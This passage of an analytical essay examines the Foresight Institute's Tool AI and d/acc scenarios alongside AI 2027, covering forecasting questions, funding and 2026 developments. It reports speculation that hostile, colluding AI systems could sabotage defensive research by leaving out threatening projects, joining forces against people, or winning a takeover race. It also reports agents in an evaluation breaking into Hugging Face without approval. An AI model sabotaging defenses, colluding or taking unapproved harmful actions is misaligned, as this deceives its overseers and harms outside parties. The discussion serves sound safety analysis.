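Batteries and seed stores would help after a storm. A deliberate attack is harder to prepare for, because spreading technology widely also helps attackers. Big Think gives the example of RFdiffusion, an AI tool that has made designing proteins much easier. It lets small laboratories work on treatments they couldn't afford before, but it could also let someone design a pathogen.

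Buterin is most optimistic about software. In *My response to AI 2027* he accepts that an attacker with the only superhuman bug finder would find plenty of flaws. But once everyone had such a tool, developers could run it before releasing their code, and attackers would find much less. This defense works better for new software than for equipment already in people's homes. A household might keep the same battery controller for 15 years, and if thousands of microgrids used that controller, a single unpatched flaw could disable them all.

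Buterin's reply to AI 2027 also depends on three conditions. The most powerful AI must not control all the local forces that provide physical security, be able to hack every defense at once, or control information so completely that nobody tries to resist. To protect people from manipulation, Buterin would give them AI systems that run on their own devices and act in their interests.

Several people questioned these conditions when Kokotajlo reposted the essay. Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before cases appeared. He added that even Covid hadn't led to massive investment in defenses against the next disaster. This objection applies even if technology improves, because people can neglect defenses they already know how to build.

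Abram Demski, another commenter, pointed out that in AI 2027 the defensive technology would come from AI. If the best systems were secretly hostile and working together, they could supply defenses that didn't work. Tom Davidson thought the systems' developers might notice. The developers could ask an AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for a separate list, and become suspicious if the AI had missed a great idea. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what an omission meant, because a hostile AI could fund plenty of impressive projects and leave out only those that threatened its plans. He accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI.

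They also disagreed about how large a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo feared that a trustworthy AI six months behind a hostile one would lose. Davidson thought six months might not matter much, since both building physical defenses and taking over the world could take years. He saw this as a reason not to merge the leading AI projects into one. Lukas Finnveden replied that several hostile systems might join forces against people and split the gains.

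Buterin's case is much stronger if defenders have at least one capable AI they can trust. Kokotajlo noted that in the "race" ending of AI 2027, nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone, so personal AI guardians wouldn't work either. Buterin still supports alignment research and a slower approach to superintelligence. The two men disagree less about a scenario with more time, which Kokotajlo agreed would leave more room to build defenses. He also shared Buterin's worry about relying on a single dominant AI, though he wanted international regulation to prevent one.

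Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of AI 2027, showing who would build the defenses and when. The d/acc scenario can't settle their argument, because it describes a future in which people have avoided the race to AGI.

### Who pays for it

Many defensive technologies are public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay. Clean air in an office building protects every tenant, so each has a reason to let the others buy the filters. Publishing designs openly makes it harder to earn money from them. Buterin concedes that avoiding central points of control makes many business models harder to use, and that companies keep most of the leading d/acc technologies proprietary.

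One of Buterin's solutions is quadratic funding, which Gitcoin has used to support open-source software. A sponsor tops up small donations to a total calculated by adding their square roots and squaring the sum. If 100 people gave a project $1 each, it could receive up to $10,000, while a single donation of $100 would attract no extra money. The method rewards broad support, but he admits that it can become a popularity contest. Projects spend effort on campaigning, and essential software that few people notice gets little.

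Buterin has since proposed "deep funding" to fix this. Jurors answer narrow questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models then estimate the answers to all the questions the jurors didn't see, and the system combines the models whose answers best match the jurors'. Buterin prefers narrow questions because people are bad at judging value on a large scale. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds, whether there were 2,000 or 200,000.

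Both methods divide money that a sponsor has already provided. They might work well for a software library that needs one skilled maintainer, but putting filters and virus sensors in every school would cost far more and probably require taxes.

Decentralization also takes continuing work. Buterin's Ethereum network is safer when no single program runs most of it, and the share of the most popular program fell from above 70 percent to under 45 percent. He credits deliberate effort by the community and doesn't think the market alone would have done it. Ethereum's users at least have a shared reason to make that effort, since a network failure would hurt them all. A town that goes without virus sensors to save money also puts its neighbors at risk, and they may have no way to make it pay without some higher authority.

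## How the scenarios were received and what happened next

Foresight wanted criticism it could check against events as well as forum comments, so it worked with Metaculus to publish forecasting questions about key milestones in both scenarios. People can answer them until 2030. Foresight also offered $5,000 in prizes for the eight people who wrote the best comments on the questions. That competition ended in November 2025, according to the Foresight Institute.

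### Forecasting the milestones

On Metaculus, people estimate how likely an event is, and the site combines their estimates. In November 2025, for example, Metaculus showed a 5 percent chance that the United States, Russia or China would detonate a nuclear device before April 2026. The question specifies the countries, the event and the deadline, so people can agree afterwards on whether it happened.

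Milestones in a scenario are rarely that precise. "Microgrids become common" could mean a few hundred towns or half the country. To make it testable, someone could ask whether microgrids will supply at least 5 percent of US electricity in 2029, according to the Department of Energy. That would test the d/acc scenario's assumption that local power can pay for itself. For Tool AI, a question could ask whether any national government will pay its citizens a dividend from shares in AI companies before 2030, which would test whether governments are willing to share the gains. (Both examples are invented.)

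Even when it is clear whether a milestone has happened, that may be weak evidence of which future is coming. Suppose someone gives the Tool AI future a 20 percent chance and then sees one of its milestones happen. If the milestone had a 90 percent chance in that future and a 60 percent chance otherwise, the estimate should rise only to about 27 percent. With a 10 percent chance otherwise, it should rise to about 69 percent. Better software for radiologists would be weak evidence because it would probably arrive in a race to AGI too. An international agreement to restrict agents would be much stronger evidence.

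Metaculus also hosts conditional questions, which suit these scenarios well. For one pair from November 2025, forecasters estimated the chance of a successful coup in Africa or Latin America before February 2026 if the United States attacked Venezuela before 2026, and the chance if it didn't. They gave 12 percent with an attack and 11 percent without one, so they evidently expected an attack to make little difference.

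A similar pair of forecasts could test whether strict liability would keep people in charge of AI systems. Forecasters would estimate how many large companies will require human approval for important decisions in 2029, first assuming a liability law and then assuming none. If the two estimates were close, Aguirre's main proposal would look weak. A large gap would be harder to interpret, because companies in a country that passed such a law might already have been more cautious.

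The questions also stop at 2030, but the scenarios run to 2035. A government could meet every milestone up to 2030 and then give in to competition.

Foresight was sensible to reward comments, since nobody would know for years whose forecasts were right. Unlike a probability, a good comment can also explain which condition is most likely to fail. But the judges had to pick winners before events could show whether the winning arguments were correct.

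Foresight's project can be confused with the "AI Pathways workshop" that Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute organized two years earlier, in 2023, which led to Metaculus' *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts*. Professional forecasters and subject experts at the workshop also combined scenarios with probabilities, but they used them to look for the policies that would most reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI.

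### Combining the two futures

The prize was still open when Erkers appeared on the Future of Life Institute's podcast on 26 September 2025. According to the institute, she and the host discussed the trade-offs between safety and speed, how people could combine the two pathways, and what different groups could do to bring about a better future. The show notes also list chapters on the trade-offs of decentralization, uncertainties and concerns, and the funding of pilot projects.

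The two scenarios could support each other. A government might require large AI companies to keep people in charge of important decisions, while paying for vaccines, air filters and more secure software in case somebody broke the rules. Restraint would give defenders the extra time Kokotajlo thought they would lack, and better defenses would limit the damage if restraint failed.

Supporters of Tool AI and d/acc would still disagree about some technologies. RFdiffusion, the protein-design program, is a narrow tool that leaves decisions to scientists, so it fits the Tool AI scenario easily, but supporters of d/acc would also have to ask whether it helps attackers more than defenders. A program that continuously found and repaired security flaws without human approval would be an excellent defensive technology, but as an agent it would not fit the Tool AI scenario easily. A combined policy would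 need a rule for such cases, perhaps allowing the program to act alone only on software whose owners had agreed and could reverse its changes.

The number of developers is a bigger source of conflict. If each one has a 95 percent chance of respecting a limit on agents in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply that year is 86 percent with three developers and 36 percent with twenty. d/acc would spread advanced AI among more groups, making the restraint in the Tool AI scenario harder to maintain. Keeping it in a few companies would make the limit easier to enforce but give those companies the power that Buterin fears.

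One compromise would be to spread narrow tools widely and strictly control only the most general systems. Small groups could run their own translation or medical software without running a model that could easily become an agent. This would work as long as general models needed industrial hardware. Buterin expects ordinary laptops to be able to run them before long, so the compromise could be temporary.

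Pilot projects could settle some of the practical questions. A city could put air filters in half its schools, chosen at random, and compare absences over the winter. A town could run a microgrid for a few years and publish what it earned. Both would help the funders Foresight hopes to reach by testing whether a technology works and whether people will pay for it. No pilot could show whether rival companies would give up profitable agents, because everyone in a pilot has already agreed to take part.

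### How much attention the project attracted

By April 2026, eight months after the launch, the Foresight Institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum had four comments and a score of 44, which reflects readers' votes. One comment linked to Foresight's podcast with Aguirre, one was a reply from Erkers, and the other two contained the detailed objections about batteries, container farms and agents.

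Some of the discussion probably took place elsewhere. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out*, a short post on LessWrong, directed readers to the other forum for the full announcement and to Metaculus for the questions. Erkers also asked the commenter to repeat his points on Metaculus, since Foresight had set up the prize to attract comments like his.

AI 2027 probably had a far larger audience. 80,000 Hours estimated that it had a million early visitors, though visitors can't be compared directly with comments, since most people who read a report never comment on it.

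AI 2027 had several advantages. Its lead author was known for an accurate earlier forecast, and its story of a race that could end in human extinction was easy to turn into a video. Readers could also start checking it almost at once. In its scenario, the leading companies release agents to the public in the summer of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic released theirs that May, a month after it was published. Petrini and Erkers couldn't build a reputation through accurate predictions because they never claimed their scenarios would happen.

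Metaculus gave AI Pathways more prominence than the forum did. In November 2025 its menu featured the project's questions along with those on AI 2027 and a handful of other topics. By June 2026 Metaculus had dropped both from the menu, which by then included the war in Iran and the US midterm elections. Interest on forecasting sites tends to follow the news, so this doesn't show that forecasters had lost interest in Foresight's scenarios in particular. Aguirre and Turan both contributed to the scenarios and have ties to Metaculus, so the earlier prominence wasn't an independent endorsement.

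Nathan Labenz gave the project one of its clearest recommendations on his AI podcast, The Cognitive Revolution. In the episode *My Positive Vision for the AI Future, from the Existential Hope Podcast*, he encouraged everyone to look at AI Pathways and Tomorrow's AI, and to help work out how such futures could go well. He often tells his listeners that "the scarcest resource is a positive vision for the future". He was introducing an interview that Erkers had done with him for her own podcast, so the recommendation is better evidence that her outreach worked than that the reports were spreading by themselves.

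Few outsiders have published detailed reviews of the scenarios, and there is little evidence that teachers or policymakers have used them. Much of the visible support came from organizations already connected to the project, especially the Future of Life Institute, where two of the contributors work.

The ideas had supporters before the scenarios appeared, which makes the project's influence difficult to measure. Aguirre had already discussed how to distinguish Tool AI from "replacement AI", and what this could mean for policy, in Foresight Institute's *Will AI replace us or help us thrive?* According to the Future of Life Institute, he continued to argue for tools in his 2026 essays. A politician who took up the idea today could easily have found it in his work. The small response to AI Pathways is weak evidence against the ideas, because people who never read the reports can't have rejected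 them.

### Agents, an attack and three proposals

Sixteen months of events can't confirm or refute a scenario for 2035. Petrini and Erkers didn't choose the events below as tests, and someone else might reasonably pick others or interpret these differently.

The spread of agents is the clearest departure from the Tool AI scenario. In a summer 2025 video, an 80,000 Hours presenter said that most AI products on sale were still narrow tools. He compared the agents that AI 2027 had predicted for that summer to enthusiastic interns who were sometimes "shockingly incompetent". A year later, agents were doing some of the most advanced technical work in the world. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

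People supervised that work, so it doesn't automatically break the rule that humans should stay in charge. If researchers chose the goals, understood the results and could stop Claude at any point, Aguirre might accept much of it. But supervision gets harder as AI leads more of the work. If a team of ten can properly review 100 experiments a week and its agents start running 1,000, the team has to skip most of the reviews, rely on another AI to do them, or slow the agents down. The Tool AI scenario depends on companies slowing down, even when a competitor may not.

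The figure also matters for the hope that Tool AI could serve as an interim stage, because agents that speed up AI research could shorten the time society has to prepare for AGI. Providing that time was the main reason to have an interim stage. Agents used only for other work, such as selling insurance, would be much less of a problem for Erkers's argument.

Labenz gave a reason to think a slower approach would sacrifice less than its critics fear. He told Erkers that existing AI was powerful enough to automate most cognitive work, but that connecting it to the necessary data and systems would take five to ten years, and probably longer. If he was right, people could keep getting new benefits for years even if AI models stopped improving. His point supports a pause better than it supports Tool AI, though, because automating most cognitive work would leave much less for people to decide.

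METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation the previous month. The attack supports a concern behind each scenario. The agents took harmful actions that no person had approved, which advocates of Tool AI want to prevent. Hugging Face had no control over OpenAI's tests, so it needed its own defenses, as Buterin would argue. The attack is much weaker evidence that either solution would work. A ban on agents would have prevented it only if OpenAI had obeyed, and better security would have had to withstand a large group of capable attackers.

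Politicians have meanwhile begun to consider stronger rules. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far* (2026), Shakeel Hashim of the publication Transformer doubted that an earlier federal bill, GAAIA, would pass, because House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a success before the midterm elections and Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical too. The elections are now over, but that removes only the first obstacle.

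By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harmed outsiders.

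The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Aguirre's plan. Besides imposing liability, it would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which could give society some of the time that an interim stage is supposed to provide. It would not require developers to build tools instead of agents, since a regulator could approve an agent that passed its tests. A federal regulator also fits poorly with d/acc, although Buterin supports liability for users as well as developers.

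Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028. By comparison, Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months.
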